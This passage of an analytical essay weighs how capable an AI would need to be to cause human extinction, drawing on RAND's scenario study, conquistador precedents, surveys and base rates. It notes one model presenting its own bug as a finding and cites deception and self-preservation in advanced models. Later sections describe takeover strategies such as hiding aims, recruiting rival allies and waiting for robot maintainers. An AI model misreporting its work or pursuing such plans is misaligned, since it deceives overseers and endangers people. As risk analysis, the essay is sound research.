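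The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* against concluding that the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, because they may have met mostly the easier requirements, and staff would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities.

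The leading models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. They fell short on tasks that needed broader judgement, such as designing informative experiments or interpreting the results. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered graphic, while an Epoch designer made a clean and simple one.

Newer models were available by November, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six in that round met Epoch's employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's general index of AI capability.

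The October scores may understate progress, because Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time. Still, these weaknesses would matter in a conflict, because an AI that mistakes its own error for a discovery is badly suited to a plan that has to work the first time.

The card-based strategy game Slay the Spire shows a similar gap and is easier to score. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went in six months from struggling to win at all to winning over 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model wins 20 per cent and top human players win about 85 per cent. Luck in the cards may make some games unwinnable, so the highest possible win rate could be below 100 per cent, but it is at least what top players already achieve.

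### Driving and hacking

Driving has a natural ceiling, since no driver can have fewer than zero crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published safety data covering well over 100 million miles. By the company's figures, its cars have roughly 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would. Where people would have 100 such crashes, Waymo's cars would have about 20. A perfect driver could therefore prevent at most 20 more, and in practice fewer, because other drivers cause some of them. However, Waymo's cars already travel about five times as far between injury crashes as people do, and that ratio could keep growing as long as any crashes remain.

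Waymo's result shows that AI can beat people at a physical task on busy streets. Waymo's AI had practiced for years on public roads while engineers corrected its mistakes, and a hostile AI would be unlikely to get that much help with a new weapon.

Hacking is closer to what an AI would need in a conflict. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Within days, it published a more urgent assessment of the technology, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

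According to the agency, the attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap, openly available AI models or with access from illegal resellers. Their advantage came from quantity, as it did for the AI persuaders. The software searches everywhere, so it can find in minutes a forgotten password that might have gone unnoticed for years. Searching this widely also makes it easy to detect for now, which would be a serious problem for an AI that had to prepare in secret.

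## Scenario studies of what killing everyone would take

An AI that broke into thousands of computers could do enormous damage without killing many people. In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of what an AI would need in order to kill everyone.

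### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. The researchers considered only whether an AI could kill people, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count a disaster that left survivors. They then worked out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

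They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has too few warheads to hit everyone directly or contaminate all the farmland, even if the AI fired every one. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Billions might die, but some people would probably live through the nuclear winter.

The finding on pathogens is less clear. In *Scientific American*, Vermeer calls them a plausible extinction threat. But according to extracts from the full report in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team couldn't determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, and couldn't rule it out. The AI's main problem would be communities that isolated themselves once they heard about the pandemic.

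The most worrying result concerned climate change. People could survive faster ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But the team concluded that someone who deliberately mass-produced much stronger greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable. They called this a true extinction threat that might disprove their own hypothesis. They added that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental, and that anyone who tried it would have to hide a huge industrial effort from international monitors.

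The hypothesis held for only one of the three dangers. This is compatible with Vermeer's other conclusion, which most press coverage has repeated, that killing everyone would be very hard. The study is good evidence that extinction would take far more than a catastrophe would, but weak evidence that extinction is impossible, because the researchers examined only three methods and could not rule out two of them.

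### Why numbers and dispersal protect the species

The world has about 8.3 billion people. If a pathogen killed 99.99 per cent of them, the number left would be

8,300,000,000 × 0.0001 = 830,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the population. A disaster that killed 99.99994 per cent of humanity would still leave about 5,000 people alive, so it wouldn't be extinction.

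Suppose that each of N people has the same small chance p of surviving, independently of everyone else. The chance that nobody survives is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

The chance of extinction is even when pN equals ln 2, or about 0.693, where p is each person's independent chance of surviving and N is the population. For 8.3 billion people, that makes p about one in 12 billion. An attack that left each person a one-in-a-million chance of surviving would almost certainly fail to cause extinction, because about 8,300 people would live.

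Everyone in a remote valley may live or die together, so it makes more sense to count groups than individuals. If there were 1,000 isolated groups and each had a 1 per cent chance of surviving independently of the others, the chance of losing them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If each had only a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving, the chance of losing them all would rise to 37 per cent. Dispersal therefore gives excellent protection against dangers that strike each group separately, but much less against something that reaches everyone at once, such as an uninhabitable climate, or against an enemy that searches for survivors.

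RAND notes that a capable attacker might combine methods, so no single method would have to be nearly perfect. If two methods were independent and each spared one person in 10,000, together they would leave about 83 people. They probably wouldn't be independent, because someone on a remote island is hard to reach by any method. RAND also warns that a small surviving population could die out in a later natural disaster.

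### What an AI would need

RAND lists four things that an AI would need in all three scenarios:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- the ability to connect with key physical systems that computers control
- the ability to survive and operate without humans to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection

Vermeer expects the attempt to fail if any of the four is missing, but thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

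The first item is a motive. Of the other three, the ability to persuade and deceive depends most on the AI's own skill, and AI already outperforms trained people in short written conversations. The other two depend heavily on what people have built. For example, even a very capable AI can't repair a power line if no machine can climb a pylon.

RAND also concludes that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. MIRI describes a different danger, in which an AI expands its own industry so fast that waste heat and pollution make the Earth uninhabitable within months. Nobody would have to intend extinction, so the first item, intent, isn't always necessary, though this doesn't contradict RAND's findings about the three methods. An AI with that much industry would already control physical systems and wouldn't need human maintenance.

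### Seizing control first

Critics of the study object that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods that human researchers chose. They also think RAND set the wrong test, because people who seize power rarely kill all their subjects and instead show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. An AI that had done this could cause extinction later, by any means and as slowly as it liked.

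Their example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. That was about one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million people.

This figure greatly understates what conquest takes. Germany had already invaded with a large army, and more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in five days of fighting. The queen and the government had left for London. The Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht next, and nobody doubted that they could. The attack on Rotterdam persuaded a losing army to stop, which is much easier than subduing a country without having invaded it. An AI with no army would first have to acquire one or make some other credible threat.

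The years after the Dutch surrender support the critics better than the surrender itself does. The occupiers governed largely through Dutch officials and murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, some 100,000 people. Control of the country let them kill most of a group that could not effectively resist and had not known in 1940 what was coming.

An AI that gained lasting control of the world would no longer have to hide, and it could wait until it had machines to replace its human maintainers before killing everyone. The extinction threshold might then be only slightly higher than the threshold for taking over. Foreign armies freed the Dutch from German occupation after five years, but there would be no foreign armies to free people from an AI that controlled the whole world.

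But people surrender because they expect to live. If they knew an AI meant to kill them all, they would have no reason to stop fighting, so the AI would have to hide its aim or adopt it only after it had won. RAND studies loss of control as a separate danger, and its *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* calls that danger increasingly plausible because researchers have seen warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves.

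### Conquerors who were outnumbered

An AI without an army might recruit one. In *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo examines three commanders who conquered much larger opponents in the early sixteenth century.

| Commander | His own troops | Opponent | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 at first | Aztec Empire | Native allies, smallpox |
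| Francisco Pizarro | Fewer than 200 at first | Inca Empire | A recent civil war, native allies, disease |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 | Ports around the Indian Ocean | Stronger support from home, some local allies |

Kokotajlo thinks that a moderate lead in technology, strategy and diplomacy can be enough to take over the world. In a later talk, he says he wrote the essay against what he calls a simplistic model of military takeover, in which the conqueror needs more power than everybody else combined (Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*). He imagines Cortés finding 500 local warriors, giving them his equipment, training them and going home. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. The Spanish and Portuguese also had experience from decades of seizing islands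 and ports, and Pizarro could copy Cortés's trick of taking the emperor hostage.

Critics reply that disease won the Americas. A rough calculation helps to separate the causes. Kokotajlo puts Cortés's original force at about a thousandth of the Aztec capital's troops. Native allies later made up about 98 per cent of his army, so the whole army was about 50 times the size of its Spanish part. Smallpox reached the capital in 1520. If it cut Aztec strength by 90 per cent, the odds against Cortés fell from 1,000 to one to

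1,000 / (50 × 10) = 2

or two to one. Steel armour, horses and good generalship could plausibly account for the rest. The sum is crude, since smallpox killed Cortés's allies too. One critic also thinks that a society which loses nine-tenths of its people barely functions, so that its power falls by much more than nine-tenths. But even on these figures, the allies mattered more than the epidemic.

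It is harder to say how much credit Cortés deserves for the allies. *Precedents for the unprecedented* attributes his victory partly to good timing and to alliances with peoples who resented Aztec rule. The Tlaxcalans, his most important allies, had been at war with the Aztecs for generations. They fought the Spanish first and then decided to use them. Cortés skilfully exploited a division he hadn't created, and in a more united Mexico he would have had much less division to exploit.

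Kokotajlo answers the point about disease with Afonso, whose opponents had long been exposed to the same illnesses and had their own guns. Afonso was still outnumbered in most of his battles. But he had better ships and naval guns, got more reinforcements from home than the other two, and captured harbours without trying to conquer the large states behind them. The Battle of Plassey in 1757 is a clearer case of skill without an epidemic. Robert Clive of the East India Company beat an army of about 50,000 with about 3,000 men, after secretly persuading one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, to hold his troops back.

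Before he read the histories in detail, Kokotajlo published *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, a collection of forecasts of what he would find. He expected guns to matter less than steel armour, horses and steel weapons, and gave that exact ranking a 20 per cent chance of being right. After reading several books, he reported that his overall opinion hadn't changed. Writing the forecasts down first was good practice, although he still judged his own essay.

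The essay also argues that the conquistadors had few failures, which is doubtful. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four members of the expedition reached Mexico. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697, and the Mapuche of southern Chile until the 1880s. The Aztec and Inca empires each had a ruler whom the Spanish could capture and a capital from which they could govern. Peoples without either were much harder to conquer, even though they had the same technological disadvantage.

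These conquests make an AI takeover from a weak starting position more believable than it is in the simple model. Rival governments or companies might each want an AI's help against the others, as the Tlaxcalans wanted Cortés's. Kokotajlo suggests picturing a war between humans and other humans with AI advisers, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge.

The conquests are poor precedents for extinction. The conquerors wanted labour and taxes, so they needed living subjects. Epidemics killed a very large share of the native population, but its descendants still number in the tens of millions. An AI that relied on human allies would lose them once they discovered that it planned to kill them too.

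### Technology that nobody has foreseen

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think we can list the methods a superintelligence would use against us. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, by Quirk, quotes passages from their book in which they expect a superintelligence to attack with "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible", as if we were Aztecs facing guns. They say the outcome of the conflict is easy to predict even though the method is not, just as we can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without working out where each molecule will end up.

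*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports a comparison of humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 that meets a modern army. The cavalry would certainly lose, but the modern army depends on factories, oil wells and trained mechanics built up over two centuries. If a modern general went back to 1825 alone, knowledge of tanks would be of very little use for many years, because nobody could make the engines. The comparison to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs has a similar flaw, since guns seem to have mattered less than allies, disease, armour and horses.

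MIRI expects a superintelligence to get around the problem of factories by concentrating on very small machinery, which takes less time to test and can multiply quickly. The AI could prepare several kinds of attack at once, and only one would have to work. Kraus accepts that better simulations and faster laboratories could greatly speed up research, but thinks microscopic self-copying factories might still be very hard to invent, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman. The need for experiments applies fully here, because the technology would be new.

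The claim is hard to test because it predicts a result without specifying a method. If somebody shows that nuclear war would leave survivors, Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the AI would use something else, and they can give the same reply for any other method. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that people who work on sudden loss of control tend to produce few concrete scenarios or risk models, and concentrate instead on preventing superintelligence or giving it the right goals. The paper has to borrow a fictional story to illustrate the risk.

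The claim could still be true, because RAND's list may leave out an important weapon that nobody has thought of yet. A survey of possible weapons in early 1933 would have missed the most important one, the atomic bomb. In September of that year Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed talk of getting useful energy from atoms as moonshine. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day, and twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs.

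We should limit our confidence in claims that are hard to test. We can predict that Stockfish will beat an amateur, even without knowing its moves, because it has played an enormous number of games, and we can predict that an ice cube will melt because people have watched a lot of ice melt. We have no comparable record for a superintelligence fighting a civilisation, because it has never happened. Yudkowsky and Soares have good grounds for saying that a much more capable opponent would surprise us. They have weaker grounds for calling its victory easy to predict, and weaker still for saying it would kill everyone, because most surprising technologies don't give their inventors the means to do that.

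Parts of the claim can be tested separately. Researchers can measure how often an AI's designs work the first time somebody builds them, how long a new device takes to reach mass production, and whether experts foresee the methods that AI finds. In mathematics, for example, the central construction in OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was completely new to Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years.

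The book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which Kraus criticises for assuming that the world barely reacts. Sable's developers do no serious safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI when a plague breaks out. Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis when it finishes training. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and no takeover has followed. An AI can therefore be extraordinary at mathematics and still be far from the extinction threshold, though this doesn't refute the story, which isn't a forecast.

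### What would raise the threshold

Sienicki and Sienicki count an AI's abilities as only one source of its power. Its power also depends on the resources it can reach, the authority people have given it and the controls around it, all of which can change while the AI stays the same.

An AI would need to be more capable to kill everyone if defenders had AI of their own. Kraus points out that there could be billions of competent AI agents by the time a superintelligence exists, and that cheap models could continually read another system's memory and messages for signs of a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to steer any of these agents, which might side with one another instead. Kraus thinks the agents might not have to be perfectly loyal to prevent a conspiracy on that scale. That seems right, because a plot with many participants fails if even a few of them report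 it. But this would be much less reassuring if most of the agents were copies of one model with the same faults.

The value of these defenders also depends on how quickly AI improves. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's essay objects that its argument relies on very fast progress. If AI took several years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, defenders could have systems nearly as good as the attacker's throughout. The Aztecs had only two years to adapt before the Spanish conquered them, but Japan, which couldn't match American warships in the 1850s, had time to buy and copy the technology and defeated Russia fifty years later.

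Existing weapons might also deter an AI, or a government that used one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several ways a superintelligence could fail to give its owner a decisive advantage. For example, it might be unable to stop a rival from retaliating with nuclear weapons, or the rival might sabotage the project before it was finished. Relying on this deterrence is risky, because a war between nuclear powers would make the survivors easier to kill.

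Isolated populations also help because preventing extinction requires only one group to survive, whereas in most security problems a single successful attack is enough to defeat the defenders. A refuge with its own food, water and power would therefore add more protection than one would expect from its size. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that backup systems must be independent of the failure they are meant to cover. A shelter isn't usefully isolated if it gets its electricity and instructions over the same network as everyone else.

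At present, AI's dependence on human industry is a large obstacle to extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments of optimists and pessimists about AI, describes one optimist's argument that AI will become superintelligent before it can maintain itself. In this optimist's view, if civilisation collapsed, the power stations and data centres would stop, and the AI with them, while some people would survive. RAND agrees that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now relies on would almost certainly shut down.

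The argument is a much stronger reason to expect that some people would survive than that most would. An AI that did not care about its own survival, or that followed the orders of people who wanted mass death, could still begin an attack it could not finish. An AI that planned to survive would wait to attack until it no longer needed people.

### What would lower it

Robots would make an AI less dependent on humans. According to the RAND study, an AI that wanted to act in the physical world would need either human helpers or generally capable robots. In separate work on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from giving a hostile AI a body. People would already have bought these robots to clean houses or move boxes, so the AI wouldn't have to build any. RAND has also described a scenario in which an AI controls robots and drones along with water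 and power supplies.

Automated factories could overturn some of RAND's findings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. RAND's conclusion that nuclear war would leave survivors applies to today's arsenals, which could grow many times larger if automation expanded the world's industry by a similar factor. Automated mines, chip plants and power stations would also let an AI keep operating without people, which is the requirement on RAND's list that looks hardest to meet today.

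People could lower the threshold by giving AI authority. One of the nuclear scenarios in the RAND study begins when a government deliberately gives AI models a role in decisions about launching weapons. Smaller grants of authority also lower the threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between a system that recommends an action and one that carries it out, because the second removes a chance for somebody to object. They add that human approval protects little if the reviewers lack the time or knowledge to refuse. Organisations usually hand over decisions because the AI makes them well, so better AI tends to lower the threshold even before any system misuses its authority.

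The level of intelligence an AI would need to cause extinction therefore depends on how much it relies on human workers. If people run the power stations and the AI has to ask them for everything it needs from a laboratory or factory, it might be able to kill a great many people and then lose its electricity. If robots do the maintenance and AI manages the laboratories, the same AI could continue until nobody was left. A society could move from the first situation to the second in a few decades, and an AI could become capable of causing extinction during that time without becoming more intelligent.

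The threshold can also rise. Vermeer opposes halting AI development, because people want its benefits and the risk is so uncertain, but recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the chemicals that heat the planet most, and better surveillance for pandemics. Each would make humanity harder to kill, whether the attacker was an AI or a person.

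## Surveys, forecasts and base rates

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers together at Asilomar in California to agree on 23 principles for developing AI. One principle is that, since researchers have no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities."

This is advice about confidence, and anyone who is sure that AI will never outdo a good engineer, or sure that it will become almost all-powerful, is ignoring it. It is not evidence about where the ceiling lies.

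Some supporters read more into the principle. Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, takes it to mean that it is safer, for now, to assume no upper limits and plan accordingly. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told Conn that cryptographers also prepare for the worst case, and that if AI turns out weaker than we feared, we will still be in great shape. Preparing for the worst case is sensible even for people who don't expect it, just as fire insurance is. But cryptographers assume a limit on how much an attacker can calculate, and no defence works against an opponent who can do anything. Yampolskiy also leaves out the downsides of preparing, which could include years of delay to useful medicines.

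Guruduth Banavar of IBM supported the principle for nearly the opposite reason, because he didn't want artificial limits on how advanced AI could become. Daniel Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the wording but worried that it would distract people from job losses and terrorists' use of AI. People with different fears could all accept the principle because agreeing to it committed them to little.

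### What AI researchers expect

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early poll that drew about 170 answers in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave machines a 50 per cent chance of reaching roughly human-level ability by 2040 to 2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching that level. The median answer was 75 per cent overall, but 50 per cent among the most-cited AI researchers who replied. Many of the other respondents had attended conferences on human-level AI or its philosophy, so they were probably more willing than most to take the idea seriously.

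AI Impacts has run larger surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offering $50 for a response. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent. Grace and colleagues found no sign that respondents differed much from non-respondents, though that is hard to check.

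One survey question is close to being about the ceiling. Respondents had to suppose that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then estimate the probability that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of that point. The median of 282 answers was 60 per cent. For two years instead of 30, the median was 10 per cent.

AI can become vastly better than people only if the ceiling is at least that high, so half of the respondents implicitly gave a high ceiling at least a 60 per cent chance, assuming machines first match people. Their estimates for the ceiling itself could be much higher, because the remaining 40 per cent also covers slow progress, wars and a decision to stop. But "vastly" is undefined, and the question compares AI with people at their jobs, which is an easier standard than civilisation as a whole.

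The median for 30 years was also 60 per cent in 2022, up from 50 per cent in 2016. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Its release seems to have led researchers to expect AI to match people sooner, but not to change their view of how far it would go afterwards.

The researchers' dates have a mixed record at best. They expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes in less than three. They expected machines to install the wiring in a new house ten years before the mathematics, so they misjudged the order as well as the speed. The order matters for extinction because an AI that can prove theorems but can't do wiring still needs people.

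### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts also asked about extinction, in three versions. No respondent saw more than one.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
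| The chance that AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second answer should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Presumably people find a disaster more believable once they are told how it might happen. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

All three versions of the question combine extinction with disempowerment, so we can't tell how much of the 5 or 10 per cent is for extinction alone. A researcher who answers 1 per cent may think the ceiling is very high but expect AI to be harmless.

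Other changes of wording had much larger effects. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines doing every occupation instead of every task, the even-chance date moved from 2047 to 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks. They also cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question included the odds of some rare events as examples. That is equivalent to a drop from 5 per cent to one in 20 million. Grace and colleagues doubt that AI researchers would move so far, because the respondents who had thought most about the risk gave higher numbers. But people who already believe in a danger also spend more time thinking about it, which could explain those higher numbers.

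Two newer surveys help to explain why the numbers vary so much, though neither can replace the large one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard a version of the first question. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range. It was probably so high mainly because people who go to an event about AI and extinction are already worried, though AI had also advanced a great deal since 2023 and the organisers had changed the wording slightly.

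*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that many knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gain power. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. They may be unconcerned because they haven't heard the arguments, or they may have ignored the arguments because they expected them to be bad. Instrumental convergence is a claim about an AI's goals, so if experts give low estimates of existential risk because they doubt it, those estimates are no evidence that AI capability has a low ceiling.

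### Sceptics and worriers who argued for months

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to get more considered forecasts than the first reactions a survey collects. Over several months, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers worked in teams and earned money for good forecasts and persuasive explanations. The median AI expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent. The two groups' forecasts barely converged during the tournament.

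Superforecasters have the better record in general, but both they and the experts in the tournament underestimated how soon AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave about a 2 per cent chance that it would happen by 2025, and the experts gave about 9 per cent. It happened in July 2025. One question can't show which group is right about 2100, but this result weakens the case for deferring to either.

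The institute's later study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), looked for the cause of the gap. It brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk and 11 people concerned about it to read, discuss and forecast for eight weeks. The concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, which left the concerned group's estimate about 170 times as high.

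Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned group. Whether AI could reach roughly human level was therefore not the main cause of their disagreement. They differed more about what would follow. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and people to respond, and thought that killing everyone would be very hard. In terms of the four-step argument, they accepted some headroom but doubted conversion and the threshold. The study did not establish how far above humans either group put the ceiling, so different views about that could still underlie their disagreement about the later steps.

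Timing explains part of the gap. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the medians were 30 and 40 per cent. The participants also looked for developments before 2030 that would change their minds. The best question they found was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would discover that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

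### Base rates

The sceptics put a lot of weight on how rarely anything threatens a whole species as widespread as ours, while some of the concerned group considered what happens when a cleverer species arrives. Each was using a *reference class*, a set of past events that a new event might resemble. The share of those events that ended in disaster is the base rate, and a forecaster can start from it and then adjust for how the new case differs. Good forecasters usually work this way because it makes them less likely to be swayed by a vivid story.

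The economist Zachary Freitas-Groff collected such classes for superhuman AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). For each class, Freitas-Groff counted how often the bad outcome occurred, converted the result into a risk over a fixed period where possible, and averaged the results from different ways of counting. The table gives some of the fifty-year risks.

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Highest figure | Weighted average |
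|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | Share of other species that die out because of it | 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everyone | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Chance that one kills everyone | 0.056% | 0.005% |

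No invention has ever caused human extinction, which makes the second row awkward to calculate. A plain count would give zero, and zero is too confident. Freitas-Groff adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary non-extinction to the record, much as Laplace's rule adds one head and one tail to a series of coin tosses. After n harmless inventions, the estimated chance for the next one is

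0.5 / (n + 1)

With 81 past inventions, this is 0.5/82, or 0.61 per cent, which matches the lowest figure in the class. With seven, it is 6.25 per cent, close to the highest. Counting nuclear weapons, nerve gas and so on one at a time, instead of grouping them into a few broad categories, therefore makes the estimated risk from AI about ten times lower. Laplace's rule would roughly double both numbers.

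The method of averaging matters just as much. Suppose one class gives a risk of 10 per cent and another gives 0.001 per cent. The ordinary average is about 5 per cent. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root, is

√(0.1 × 0.00001) = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent, fifty times lower. For the species class, Freitas-Groff's two averages are 6.7 and 0.5 per cent.

Such choices are why the final estimates for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, and one weighted average, for AI's future share of the economy, is 30.5 per cent even though the smallest figure that went into it was 34.3. The exact numbers deserve little trust, but it is informative that the high estimates come mainly from treating AI as a new species. Freitas-Groff notes that the more we rely on that comparison, the more we should worry.

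That comparison already assumes a high ceiling. Humans could destroy the habitats of other animals because we were far more capable than they were, so anyone who puts AI in this class assumes it will be similarly far beyond us, while anyone who puts it with cars and medicines assumes it won't be. Base rates therefore can't tell us how high the ceiling is, because we need a view of the ceiling to pick the class. Critics call the resulting argument "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other with the comparison it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which ones a person must rely on to reach a given estimate.

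The estimate of how much AI would control is less sensitive to the choice. The same method puts it at between 5 and 60 per cent of the resources now available to humans, with averages from 16 to 26 per cent. New species and large organisations often take over a great deal without wiping everyone else out. This pattern is consistent with the history of the conquistadors and with RAND's finding that killing everyone would be very hard.

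### Judgements from late 2026

Most current forecasts by people close to AI are about timing. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

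AI's results in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. Unlike mathematicians, AI companies don't care about understanding for its own sake. They want any method that makes training cheaper or models better, and they can measure whether it works. Patel therefore expects AI's mixture of persistence and wide knowledge to be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Patel answers the objection that AI still can't ask deep questions by saying that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

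Some direct evidence supports this too. Patel cites METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its own use of AI. But much of AI research is deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results, and Epoch AI's staff found the leading models weak at this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel accepts that models lack some basic ability to learn and that this makes them less productive at work.

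Patel's forecast that AI will match the best experts in every field implies only a minimum for the ceiling on AI capability and doesn't depend on how much further AI could go. If AI reached that level in 2045, the forecast would be wrong about the date, but the minimum would still hold.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast on 27 November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

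They disagree mainly about timing, but also about one of the lower ceilings, the limit that chips and data place on progress. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that, even with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of outside data, AI researchers could keep improving the software by many orders of magnitude, enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too weak. If Erdil is right, AI couldn't improve much further without more chips and data, which would delay progress but not stop it. Someone who expects machines to do all human work by about 2040 doesn't believe in a ceiling at the human level.

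A forecast by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is closer to the extinction threshold because it specifies what the AI could do. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Besides timing, the forecast implies a ceiling at least that high, though overthrowing a government takes much less capability than killing everyone.

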